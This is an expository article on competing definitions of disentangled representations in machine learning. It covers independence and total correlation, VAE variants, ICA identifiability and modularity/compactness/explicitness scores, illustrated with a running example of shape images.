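# Competing definitions of a disentangled representation

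## Factors of variation and the original aim of separating them

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a model computes from a raw input and then uses in place of that input. A photograph consists of hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and hardly any of them means much alone. When a face turns a few degrees towards a window, most of these values change together. Researchers call the properties behind such changes factors of variation (who the person is, which way the head points, where the light comes from). A disentangled representation encodes each factor in a separate part of the list.

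That description is loose, and no more precise version has been generally accepted. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, found a "multitude of definitions" and remarked that the definitions were themselves rather entangled. Usage of the terms also varies. According to *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), some authors use "factorized" and "disentangled" as synonyms, while others keep "factorized" for the case where each dimension controls one real factor. Much of the confusion goes back to the 2012 and 2013 papers in which Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the University of Montreal popularized the word "disentangled", because they described their goal in several ways at once.

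### A running example

Consider colour images of 64 × 64 pixels, each showing one flat figure on a black background. Four properties of the figure vary: its position p = (p₁ across, p₂ up), its orientation θ, its hue h, and its shape s, which is an arrow, a heart or a crescent. These are the ground-truth factors, y = (p, θ, h, s). A drawing program g turns these five values into an image x = g(y), which consists of 12,288 numbers. Researchers build real datasets this way. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) opens with one called Shape3D, whose six factors are the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and floor, and the viewing angle.

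An encoder f receives only the image x and computes a code from it, z = f(x). It is often trained together with a decoder, which maps the code back to an image, until the decoder's output is close to the original. *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013) points out that the pair could just copy its input if it had no further constraint, so designers restrict it, for example by giving the code far fewer numbers than the image. When a model treats the components of z as hidden causes of the image, they are called latent variables. Bengio calls them anonymous when nobody has fixed in advance what each one stands for. The training described here does not force the model's latent variables to match the ground-truth factors, which belong to the process that made the data.

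To see whether they do, one can look at the composite map m = f∘g, which goes directly from factors to code, where g draws the figure and f encodes the drawing. The notation is Zhang and Sugiyama's, as are the assumptions that every combination of factor values is possible and that g never produces the same image from two different settings of the factors. The shapes are arrows, hearts and crescents because the second assumption requires each one to look different at every orientation. A square turned by 90 degrees looks the same as before, so no encoder could recover its orientation, and the fault would lie with the choice of factors.

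Three encoders serve as examples. The copying code is z = (p₁, p₂, θ, h, s), so m does not affect it. The mixing code replaces p₁ and h, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, with their sum and difference, giving z = (p₁ + h, p₂, θ, p₁ − h, s). A figure with p₁ = 0.5 and h = 0.2 then has 0.7 and 0.3 in the first and fourth places. Repainting it to h = 0.4 without moving it changes both numbers, to 0.9 and 0.1. The code is therefore entangled, although p₁ and h can still be recovered as half the sum and half the difference of the two numbers. The shape-only code is z = s.

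### Mutual information and conditional independence

The mutual information of two variables U and V measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is defined as I(U;V) = H(U) − H(U|V), where H(U) = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u) is the entropy of U in bits and H(U|V) is the average entropy that remains once V is known. It is zero exactly when U and V are independent. If the three shapes are equally common, shape has an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. A coordinate with the values 1, 2 and 3 for arrow, heart and crescent shares all 1.58 bits with shape, while one that only marks hearts shares 0.92 bits. Mutual information does not measure how hard that information is to extract. The first coordinate fully identifies the shape, but no single threshold separates hearts from the other two shapes because the heart's value lies between theirs. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant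 representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* makes the same distinction for neurons, where mutual information sets an upper bound on what a cell can convey about an object's identity but does not determine how easily a linear decoder could read it.

U and V are conditionally independent given a third variable W if p(u, v | w) = p(u | w) p(v | w) for every value w that can occur. Once W is known, V gives no further information about U. Variables that are dependent overall can be independent once W is fixed. Suppose half of the images come from a collection in which 90 per cent of the figures are red and, independently, 90 per cent are arrows, and the other half come from a collection in which both shares are 10 per cent. Hue and shape are independent within each collection, but in the pooled data 41 per cent of the images show red arrows, whereas independence would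 give 25 per cent.

Fixing W can also make independent factors dependent. *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), uses the example of a burglar alarm that earthquakes sometimes trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on 1 per cent of days, independently, and that either one always sets off the alarm. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is about 50 per cent. If the radio then reports an earthquake, that chance falls back to 1 per cent. The same can happen with images. If a coloured lamp could light the figure, a red patch might come from red paint or from red light, and evidence for one would count against the other, even if whoever made the images chose paint and lamp separately. Factors that are independent over a dataset can therefore be dependent given a particular image.

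*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) assumes that, in data that unfold over time, the factors at one moment are independent given the earlier states and actions. The factors can still be correlated across the dataset. For example, hue may follow position with a one-frame delay, but neither can affect the other within a single frame. The assumption is reasonable if the frames are close enough together in time, because causal effects can't travel faster than light.

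### Separating factors without discarding them

Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, started from photographs of faces. Images of two people with the same expression can be farther apart in pixel space than images of one person with two different expressions. Identity dominates the pixel differences, which makes expressions harder to recognise. The usual remedy at the time was pooling, which passes on only a summary of a group of low-level detectors, such as their sum or maximum. If the detectors in a group respond to the same face with various expressions, the summary no longer changes with expression. This invariant feature is useful for recognising people, but if it is the only feature that represents a person, later stages of the system have no information about the expression.

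Bengio and colleagues distinguished disentangling from learning invariant features: "The central difference is the preservation of information." The shape-only code is invariant to position, orientation and hue. It shares 1.58 bits with shape and none with any other factor, so the figure's colour cannot be recovered from it. They argued for disentangling because one seldom knows beforehand which factors will matter, and several tasks with different needs may use the same features. They concluded that the safest course is to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical. If the code must be smaller, they would first drop the local directions of variation that are least represented in the training data.

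This proposal still uses invariance, but at a smaller scale. Desjardins and colleagues describe a block of 25 edge detectors that covers five orientations in five colours. Ten binary variables can replace the 25 detectors, five for orientation and five for colour. Each orientation variable pools over the colours and each colour variable pools over the orientations, so each is invariant to the other property, but the ten together keep both. This illustrates the general aim, which is to make each part of the code invariant to every factor except its own while the whole code preserves them all. The example also suggests why the paper's title includes "entangling". In the model, the two sets of variables multiply rather than simply add to produce an image, and encoding amounts to running this process backwards.

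Neuroscientists were already using a similar word, "untangling", with a different meaning. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) ask how the primate brain recognises an object from any angle. They treat the activity of a population of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As an object turns, shifts or changes size, its point sweeps out a curved surface, which they call the object's manifold. In the retina, the manifolds of two faces are like two sheets of paper crumpled together. They never touch, but no flat plane separates them. Untangling means re-encoding the activity so that a plane can separate them. As evidence that the visual system does this, they cite an experiment in which linear classifiers could read an object's category from about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, despite changes in position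 and size. The same classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size from the primary visual cortex, an early stage.

DiCarlo and Cox agree with the Montreal group about preserving information. They simulated two late-stage populations of neurons that both separate two faces perfectly. In one, every neuron ignores pose, and each manifold collapses to a point. In the other, which they prefer, the manifolds are flat and aligned with one another, so pose can still be read off. Individual neurons in this second population respond to both identity and pose. The separation is a property of the population, and single-neuron invariance is explicitly not the goal. Later work uses "untangling" in the same sense. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, for example, uses it to mean making inseparable manifolds linearly separable. In *Symmetry-Based Representations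 for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022) present "untangling" and "disentangling" as two communities' names for one hypothesis, that a good code changes in step with the world and does not discard the changes. That seems right about preserving information, but it overlooks a difference between the two terms. The mixing code is acceptable under the definition of untangling, because a linear map recovers p₁ and h from it.

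### What the early papers offered as clues

Bengio and colleagues list ten "priors", general assumptions about the world that might help a learner, and say that many of them can be seen as ways to discover and disentangle the factors, but they offer none as a definition. One can pick out five separate ideas from the list, their short passage on disentangling and Bengio's paper of the following year. Most later definitions use one of these ideas as the whole criterion.

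The most influential idea is that factors change independently. The review says that different factors "tend to change independently of each other in the input distribution". Read strictly, this requires a factorial code, one whose components are statistically independent over the data. Bengio and colleagues noted that their goal was close to independent component analysis, an older statistical method that looks for independent sources behind a signal, but they doubted that a linear version would be enough for complex real data. The strict reading has since become associated with them. Wang and colleagues credit them with a definition that refers to "distinct, independent and informative generative factors", and add that it implies statistically independent latent variables. That wording does not appear in the review's passages on disentangling, which say only that factors "tend" to change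 independently.

Two of the ten priors, both about how factors relate to one another, also give good reason to doubt that the strict reading was intended. One is that factors form a hierarchy, in which people define more abstract concepts in terms of less abstract ones. The other is that in a good representation the factors have simple dependencies, typically linear ones. Variables with a linear dependency are not independent, so independence and linear dependency cannot both be strict requirements. Suppose that figures higher in the frame tend to be redder, with hue h equal to 0.5 p₂ plus random noise, where p₂ is height. Replacing h with h − 0.5 p₂, which is just the noise, restores independence, but people have no word for "the hue that remains after allowing for height".

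Bengio's later work explicitly rejects the assumption that the factors are independent. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), which he co-wrote, describes this assumption as a departure from the original goals of deep learning. Tables and chairs, for example, are distinct concepts, but they often appear together. The paper proposes replacing independence with sparse dependency, in which the joint distribution of the high-level variables factorizes into terms that each involve only a few of them. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" makes a strong prediction from very few variables, while no comparable rule links one pixel to three others. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) had already called marginal independence "an extreme view of disentangling". Causal definitions of disentanglement developed from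 these ideas.

A third idea is that only a few factors change from one moment to the next in a sequence. A figure may drift across the screen, for example, while keeping its hue and shape. Bengio and colleagues add that factors may change on different time scales, which could help to tell them apart. They also note that some factors need a group of numbers that change together, such as an object's coordinates in space, as p does in the running example. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) uses a related idea to prove that a learner can recover the high-level variables if each depends on few others over time, or if an observed action directly affects only a few of them. Sparsity there refers to which variables influence which, not simply to how many change in a given frame. Recovery was also part of the early aim. The review gives the objective as "to recover or at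 least disentangle" the factors, so Bengio and colleagues apparently regarded recovery as the stronger achievement.

Bengio suggested that a factor might be something one could change without changing the others. *Independently Controllable Features* (2017) turns this into a criterion by requiring that each factor have a policy, a way for an agent to act, that changes that factor and no other. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) trains policies and features in pairs, so that each policy changes its own feature while changing the others as little as possible. A recent version, *From Pixels to Factors* (2025), explains the principle with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for warm or cold light. An agent can isolate each property by comparing what happens after it presses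 one switch with what happens after it presses neither, even if the lamp occasionally flickers or changes colour by itself. The definition excludes properties nobody can act on, like the lamp's weight. Hue would not be a factor for an agent that could push and turn the figures but never repaint them. The definition by symmetry transformations is related, but uses shifts, turns and changes of colour in place of an agent's actions.

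All of these ideas describe the factors, but only one also describes the code. Bengio wrote "That is what we mean" about the case where a simple transformation of the representation, such as a linear one, can predict the underlying factors, "ideally a transformation that only depends on a few elements". Linear prediction alone would be close to untangling, and the preference for a transformation that uses only a few elements makes it disentangling.

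Even so, the clause is weaker than it looks. In the mixing code, a linear map recovers both p₁ and h from the same two of the five elements. The passage doesn't specify whether two counts as "a few", and it doesn't rule out one element serving two factors. The evidence available in 2013 also showed only partial separation. In a model trained on Amazon customer reviews, some hidden units specialised in the type of product and others in whether the review was positive, but the researchers could only measure the degree of separation. Later authors split the sentence into three requirements (modularity, compactness and explicitness) to identify which part of it a given code fails.

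### Where the clues point in different directions

The choice of idea matters because the ideas don't always pick out the same factors, and showing this doesn't require a correlation in the data. Suppose the figure in a set of video clips is painted on a wheel that rolls from left to right, so that θ = θ₀ + k p₁, where k is a constant and θ₀ is the figure's angle at the left edge. Each clip starts with a random θ₀, drawn uniformly from the circle, and the frames from all the clips are shuffled together. Position and orientation are then independent, because the random starting angle removes the link between them. Position and starting angle are also independent, so independence gives no reason to prefer the pair (p₁, θ) to the pair (p₁, θ₀).

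Sparse change favors position p₁ and starting angle θ₀ as the factors, because θ₀ stays fixed within a clip while p₁ and the orientation θ change in every frame. Separate control favors position and orientation instead. Someone who can handle the figure can slide it without turning it, which changes p₁ and leaves θ alone but also changes θ₀, since θ₀ = θ − k p₁. Simple prediction from a few code elements cannot decide between the two pairs, because it applies only after someone has supplied the list of factors.

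Bengio saw this gap. He asked, "What are 'underlying factors' explaining the data?", wrote that "The answer is not obvious", and suggested that it "could be" separate control. Bengio and colleagues also said that how to turn the aim into a training objective was an unsolved question. More than a decade later, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) still begin *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* by asking "what exactly constitutes a concept?" They reject statistical independence because distinct concepts, such as hair length and gender, are often correlated, and look instead at how each factor affects the data. They count two factors as distinct if small changes in them move the image in perpendicular directions in pixel space. Bengio's 2013 list of more specific assumptions that might help a learner includes a closely related condition.

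## Disentanglement as statistical independence

The idea that the parts of a code should be statistically independent is older than the word "disentangled" and began as a proposal about the brain. To learn which sights predict food, an animal needs to know how often each sight occurs overall, because a common sight will often precede food by chance. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, pointed out that these frequencies are much easier to work out for combinations of events if the events are independent. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million combinations, too many to count separately, but if the variables are independent, twenty probabilities are enough to calculate the frequency of any combination. For example, if 30 per cent of figures are red and, independently, a third are hearts, then 10 per cent are red hearts, so an animal can judge whether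 red hearts precede food unusually often without having counted them. Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, made the same point about learning in general. If the elements are independent, an association can involve any logical function of them, not only the elements themselves.

### Factorial codes and total correlation

A code with independent components is factorial. If it also loses no information, the probability of an input is just the product of the probabilities of its code symbols:

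P(x) = P(z) = ∏ⱼ P(zⱼ)

Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, set three conditions for a binary factorial code: each symbol is 0 or 1, the code determines the input, and no symbol depends on the others. One example in the paper has four input patterns, a, b, c and d, with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. The code a = 11, b = 01, c = 10, d = 00 is factorial. Each symbol is 1 with probability 1/3, and each pattern's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 for a, 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 for d). The code a = 01, b = 00, c = 10, d = 11 identifies the patterns equally well but is not factorial. Its first symbol is 1 with probability 2/3 and its second with probability 5/9. If the symbols were independent, 11 would have probability 2/3 × 5/9 ≈ 0.37, but d occurs with probability 4/9 ≈ 0.44.

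Total correlation measures how far a code is from being factorial. If q(z) is the distribution of the code over the data, then

TC(z) = KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) ) = E[ log ( q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) ) ] = Σⱼ H(zⱼ) − H(z)

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions, and it is zero only if they are the same. Total correlation is therefore zero exactly when the components are independent. It also measures redundancy because, as the last form of the formula shows, it equals the sum of the symbols' entropies minus the entropy of the whole code. In Schmidhuber's second code, the two symbols have entropies of 0.92 and 0.99 bits and the whole code has an entropy of 1.84 bits, so the total correlation is 0.07 bits.

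This also explains what Barlow and colleagues meant by a minimum-entropy code. Among all codes that lose no information, it has the smallest sum of symbol entropies. H(z) equals the entropy of the input for all of these codes, so the code with the smallest sum also has the smallest total correlation.

*Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (2019) notes that the name "total correlation" is a little misleading, because the quantity covers every kind of dependence. Suppose two symbols are independent fair coin flips, and a third is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the remaining one, and the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

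### Predictability minimization

Barlow and colleagues had no efficient general method for finding factorial codes. Schmidhuber's method trains two sets of neural networks with opposite goals. The networks in one set, the representational units, each compute one code symbol from the input. Each unit has a matching predictor, a network that receives all the other symbols and estimates the missing one. Training alternates between two steps:

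1. The units stay fixed while each predictor changes its weights to reduce its squared error. The best it can do is to output the average value of its symbol given the others.
2. The predictors stay fixed while the units change their weights to increase that same error.

A unit whose output is constant or copies another unit's can be predicted without error. The error is largest when a unit's output varies with the input but can't be inferred from the other units' outputs, so the predictor can do no better than guess the unit's overall average. Raising the error therefore favours both information about the input and independence. Schmidhuber conjectured that a factorial code maximises the error whenever such a code exists, but proved this only for special cases. The margin can be small, as in the four-pattern example, where the factorial code scores 2 and the other code 1.9. In that example,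 training found a factorial code in seven runs out of ten.

The predictors have to be nonlinear, since a linear one would find no pattern in the coin-flip example. When Schmidhuber used more units than the inputs required, the spare ones often settled on a constant output, so the method also tended to find how many symbols were needed.

Schmidhuber expected independent symbols to be meaningful as well. If several objects move independently, nearby pixels that belong to the same object are correlated, so a factorial code should use one part of the code for the position of each object rather than spread those pixels over different symbols. This is very close to the later idea of disentangling, and it rests on the assumption that whatever is independent in the data is also a sensible unit of description.

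Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, limited the search to linear transformations. Independent component analysis looks for the linear map that makes the components of a data vector x as independent as possible. Principal component analysis, an older method, removes only correlations, and the directions it finds are always perpendicular. Engineers use independent component analysis to separate signals, for example to recover individual voices from several recordings of a noisy room. They assume that x = As, where s is a list of independent sources and A is an unknown matrix that mixes them. Barlow's method needs no such assumption because it accepts any factorial code, whereas recovering the voices requires independent components that match the original sources.

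### Independence in variational autoencoders

Hinton and Zemel trained autoencoders to find factorial codes in 1993, but most later work on independence uses the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder returns a probability distribution for each image instead of a single code. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe the usual version. For an image x, the encoder gives each latent variable zⱼ a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the code is a random sample from these Gaussians. Training maximises

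E[log p(x|z)] − β KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the code's distance from the prior p(z), a fixed distribution in which the latent variables are independent standard Gaussians. The original VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE of 2017 usually has a larger β, which pushes the code harder towards the prior.

A factorial prior does not guarantee a factorial code. Nor does it help that the encoder's Gaussians are independent for each image, because variables can be independent given an image and still dependent over the dataset. What matters is q(z), the average of q(z|x) over all images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, worked out how the penalty affects it. If one multiplies and divides the ratio q(z|x)/p(z) by q(z) and by ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ), takes logarithms and averages, the penalty splits into three parts:

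E[ KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ] = I(x;z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

The first part is the information that the code holds about the image, and the second is the total correlation. The third measures how far each latent variable, taken alone, is from a standard Gaussian.

Suppose that only the figure's position p₁ varies, that it follows a standard Gaussian, and that the encoder stores it in two latent variables. For a given image, each variable has mean 0.89 p₁ and variance 0.2. Over the whole dataset, each is then a standard Gaussian, so the third part of the penalty is zero. The penalty averages 2.32 bits, of which 1.58 are information about the image and 0.74 are total correlation, which arises because both variables store the same factor.

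The β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β, so raising β to encourage independence also removes information about the image from the representation. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) questions whether this extra loss of information helps disentangling at all. It introduces FactorVAE, which keeps the original VAE penalty and adds a separate one for total correlation. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues has the same aim and gives extra weight only to total correlation. The β-TCVAE objective is still a common starting point. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025), for instance, breaks its total correlation term down further.

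It is also somewhat unclear whether random samples from the encoder's Gaussians or the means of those Gaussians should be independent. The penalties apply to the samples, but researchers usually take the means as the representation. In the example above, the two means are copies of one number, so their total correlation is infinite. With more noise, the samples can be almost independent even though the means are still copies. If the latent variables have mean 0.32 p₁ and variance 0.9, the total correlation of the samples drops to 0.007 bits.

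Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found a similar gap when they trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven datasets. As they gave the penalties more weight, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, while that of the means generally rose, except with one method that directly penalises correlations between the means. A model whose samples satisfy the definition during training can therefore fail it when the means are used as the representation.

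### Independent but entangled

Total correlation alone is not a sufficient test of disentanglement. The shape-only code from the running example has a total correlation of zero because a single component has nothing to depend on. The output of an encoder that ignores the image and produces independent noise also has a total correlation of zero. Barlow and Schmidhuber avoided this problem by also requiring the code to preserve the input, and a VAE's reconstruction term serves a similar purpose. *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information* (2019) makes the general point that independence is an intrinsic property of a representation, while disentanglement also concerns its relation to the data.

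But independence is not sufficient even for codes that preserve everything. Let y₁ and y₂ be the figure's position p₁ and hue h, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and suppose that they are independent standard Gaussians. A rotation by 45 degrees (with one sign reversed) gives the code

z₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/√2,  z₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2

Each component has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(Var y₁ − Var y₂) = 0. Since z₁ and z₂ are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so their total correlation is zero. The code also preserves both factors, because applying the same two formulas to z gives back y, but each component depends equally on position and hue.

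Apart from scaling, this is the mixing code of the running example. Whether it is factorial depends on the distribution of the factors. If p₁ and h are uniform between 0 and 1 instead of Gaussian, their sum can be close to 2 only when both are close to 1, so their difference must be close to 0. The sum and difference are then uncorrelated but dependent, with a total correlation of 0.44 bits. The code is no longer factorial, even though the encoder mixes the factors in the same way. This seems a serious fault in a definition of disentanglement, which is supposed to describe how a code represents its factors.

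### Linear and nonlinear mixtures

Statisticians had encountered the rotation problem decades earlier in factor analysis, which explains data as a linear mixture of a few hidden Gaussian factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why the problem has no solution there. The joint density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation doesn't change it. Rotating the factors and undoing the rotation in the mixing matrix therefore gives exactly the same distribution of data.

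Comon proved that when a linear mixture has as many observed variables as independent sources and its matrix A is invertible, the data determine A, up to the order and scale of the sources, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian (Wang and Seigal, 2026, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*). The reason is the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two linear combinations of independent variables are independent, any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. When no source is Gaussian, two independent components therefore cannot share a source, so each component of a complete code contains exactly one. The same holds with one Gaussian source, because two components that shared only that source would be correlated.

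Images, however, are not linear mixtures. Moving a figure changes pixels in a way no matrix could reproduce, and an encoder that undoes such a process must also be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence does very little to narrow down the solution in the nonlinear case. Given any two continuous variables u and v, one can replace v with its rank among all cases that have the same u, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. The rank is uniform whatever the value of u, so it is independent of u. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence "absurd", since by independence alone any observed variable could count as an independent component, including the brightness of a single pixel in an image.

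The same method gives an entangled factorial code for uniform factors, where the simple rotation failed. Let p₁ and h again be uniform between 0 and 1, and let t = p₁ + h. The first component of the code is the rank of t among all figures, and the second is the rank of p₁ among figures with the same t. For t up to 1, the first rank is t²/2. The second is p₁/t, because p₁ is uniform between 0 and t among figures with the same t. (For t above 1 the formulas are slightly different.) A figure with p₁ = 0.5 and h = 0.2 has t = 0.7 and the code (0.245, 0.71). Repainting it to h = 0.4 gives t = 0.9 and the code (0.405, 0.56). The two components are independent and uniform, like p₁ and h, and together they determine both factors, but each component depends on both factors.

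Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many one-to-one maps preserve the joint distribution while making every component depend on every factor. One therefore cannot tell from images alone which variables are the original factors. Extra assumptions about the factors or the mixing process can make this possible, and the definition of disentanglement as recovery of the true variables depends on such assumptions.

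### Independence as a definition and as a means

The best argument for independence is that one can test it without knowing the factors. One can compute total correlation from the codes alone, whereas any definition that compares a code with ground-truth factors requires somebody to list and measure those factors first, which is easy for images made with a drawing program but close to impossible for ordinary photographs. Independence also rules out storing the same information twice, which is a real defect in a code. And it preserves the advantage Barlow originally described, that one can calculate the frequency of any combination from the frequencies of its parts.

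If the true factors are independent, a code that holds each of them in its own component must be factorial, so a high total correlation is evidence that the code has not separated them this way. In this setting, *Disentangling by Factorising* is right to call low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient" for meaningful disentangling. When the factors are correlated, low total correlation is not necessary, because a faithful copy of them is correlated too.

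Some authors treat independence as the definition. *Information Dropout* (2016) states that researchers often mention disentanglement but seldom formalise it, and proposes total correlation as the measure. By that measure, the rotated Gaussian code is perfectly disentangled. Others also require the code to separate the underlying factors. In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) assume that independent Gaussian sources generate the data and want a separate part of the code for each source. This requirement excludes the rotated code, but independence cannot enforce it, because Gaussian sources are the ones that can remain independent after rotation.

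Much of the VAE literature uses independence only as a means of achieving disentanglement. Burgess and colleagues define a disentangled representation as one whose single latent variables are sensitive to single factors and relatively insensitive to the rest. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) requires that changing one latent variable, with the others fixed, change only one aspect of the image, and penalises total correlation to achieve this. Chen and colleagues call a factorial representation "a good starting point" and leave the definition open. On this view, the rotated code is a case where the method fails, and the definition of disentanglement is unaffected. This seems the better way to understand the role of independence, because a definition that accepts the wrong code is too weak, while a penalty on total correlation can be useful even if it sometimes leads to that code.

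If independence is only a means, something else must explain why a β-VAE often learns latent variables that line up with the factors. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the cause is the code's limited capacity. An error of a few pixels in a figure's position harms the reconstruction more than a small error in its rotation, so a model with little capacity should store position more precisely. The encoder adds independent noise to each latent variable, so it can give two factors different levels of precision only by storing them in different variables, rather than mixing them as a rotated code would.

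Their test supports part of this account. They gave a model the true factors of simple white shapes and gradually raised the total information it could use. Below about 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the model used all its capacity for position. It began to encode size at around 6 nats, and shape and rotation later. Because the model received the factors already separated, the test shows that it allocates different amounts of capacity to different factors, but not that an encoder would separate them for this reason. The horizontal and vertical positions also received equal shares throughout. A difference in precision might therefore explain why a model separates position from size, but it doesn't explain why the model would describe position by the horizontal and vertical axes rather than the two diagonals.

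## Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Disentanglement is often summarized as "one factor, one dimension", which combines two requirements. Each dimension of the code should track one factor, and each factor should sit in one dimension. A code can meet either requirement without the other. If it stores the figure's hue in two dimensions that track nothing else, it meets the first but not the second. A code could also pack position and hue into a single number by alternating their decimal digits, so that p₁ = 0.51 and h = 0.27 become 0.5217. Each factor then sits in one dimension, but that dimension tracks both.

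Two pairs of researchers drew this distinction independently. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, wanted to compare learned codes without relying on looking at pictures, which was then the standard method. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, needed to evaluate a new training method. Both pairs added a third requirement, that one can recover the factors from the code, and arrived at nearly the same three criteria under different names.

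| Requirement | Eastwood and Williams | Ridgeway and Mozer |
|---|---|---|
| Each dimension carries information about at most one factor | disentanglement | modularity |
| Each factor sits in one dimension | completeness | compactness |
| The factors can be recovered from the code | informativeness | explicitness |

The first row often causes confusion because Eastwood and Williams use "disentanglement" for one criterion, while most authors use it for the whole idea. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of the available scores, uses Ridgeway and Mozer's names. The definitions in the second row also differ slightly. Eastwood and Williams want a single dimension for each factor, whereas Ridgeway and Mozer allow "one or only a few". For Eastwood and Williams, the ideal code is a copy of the factors, possibly reordered and rescaled, and any spare dimensions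 carry no information about the factors.

### From criteria to scores

To score modularity, Ridgeway and Mozer estimate the mutual information between every dimension and every factor. For a dimension zⱼ, let y* be the factor about which it carries the most information. With N factors, the score of that dimension is

1 − Σ I(zⱼ; yₖ)² / ( (N − 1) · I(zⱼ; y*)² )

where the sum runs over all the factors except y*. The score is 1 if the dimension carries information about one factor only, and 0 if it carries the same amount about all of them. The score of the whole code is the average over its dimensions.

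In a simpler version of the running example, the figure is on the left or right (0 or 1) and is blue or red (0 or 1), with all four combinations equally common. One possible code is (side, side + colour). The first number carries 1 bit about side and none about colour, so it scores 1. The second number is 0 or 2 half the time, which reveals both factors, and 1 the other half, which reveals neither. It therefore carries 0.5 bits about each factor and scores 1 − 0.5²/0.5² = 0. The modularity of the code is the average of the two scores, 0.5.

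Eastwood and Williams work in the opposite direction. They train one regressor per factor to predict that factor from the whole code, and record how heavily each prediction relies on each number. For a given number, they turn these weights into proportions pₖ that add up to 1, and score it as

1 + Σ pₖ log_N pₖ

which is 1 minus the entropy of the proportions, measured so that the maximum is 1. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the numbers on which the predictions rely most. The completeness score applies the same formula to one factor's weights across all the numbers in the code.

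The two methods can give low scores to different dimensions. In the example, a linear regressor recovers side as the first number, and colour as the second number minus the first. It therefore needs the first number for both factors and the second for colour only. With every variable scaled to the same spread, as Eastwood and Williams prescribe, the first number is equally important for recovering both factors and scores 0, while the second scores 1. Ridgeway and Mozer's scores are exactly the reverse, because their method measures how the factors determine the code, while Eastwood and Williams's measures which parts of the code are needed to recover the factors. Eastwood and Williams also say in words that each code variable should respond to changes in only one factor. The first number meets that criterion, since changing the figure's colour never affects it, so in this case their score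 does not match their own description.

Different formulas can also give different modularity scores for the same information values. Suppose there are two binary factors, and a dimension has 1 bit of information about one and 0.5 bits about the other. Ridgeway and Mozer's formula squares these values, which makes the smaller one count for less, and gives 0.75. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) uses the largest value's share of the total, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.33. The entropy formula gives 0.08. All three formulas agree on the best and worst cases, but a score between those extremes means little unless the formula is named.

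Ridgeway and Mozer's score has a more serious weakness, which is that it can give a top score to a dimension that carries hardly any information. Because it divides by the largest value, a dimension with 0.01 bits of information about one factor and none about the rest scores 1, the same as a perfect copy. When Carbonneau and colleagues replaced a perfect code with more and more noise, the score stayed too high, and they concluded that it does not reliably measure modularity. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) similarly describes both pairs' scores as inaccurate and unstable for noisy dimensions. Hsu and colleagues partly address this by discarding dimensions that barely vary.

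Any score that compares one dimension with one factor at a time is also only a partial test of modularity, which is defined in terms of dependence. Suppose the second number of the code records only whether side and colour have the same value. Moving the figure always changes this number, and so does repainting it, so it depends on both factors. But it carries zero bits about side alone and zero about colour alone, so the formula divides zero by zero. If one treats the dimension as dead and drops it, the rest of the code scores a perfect 1.

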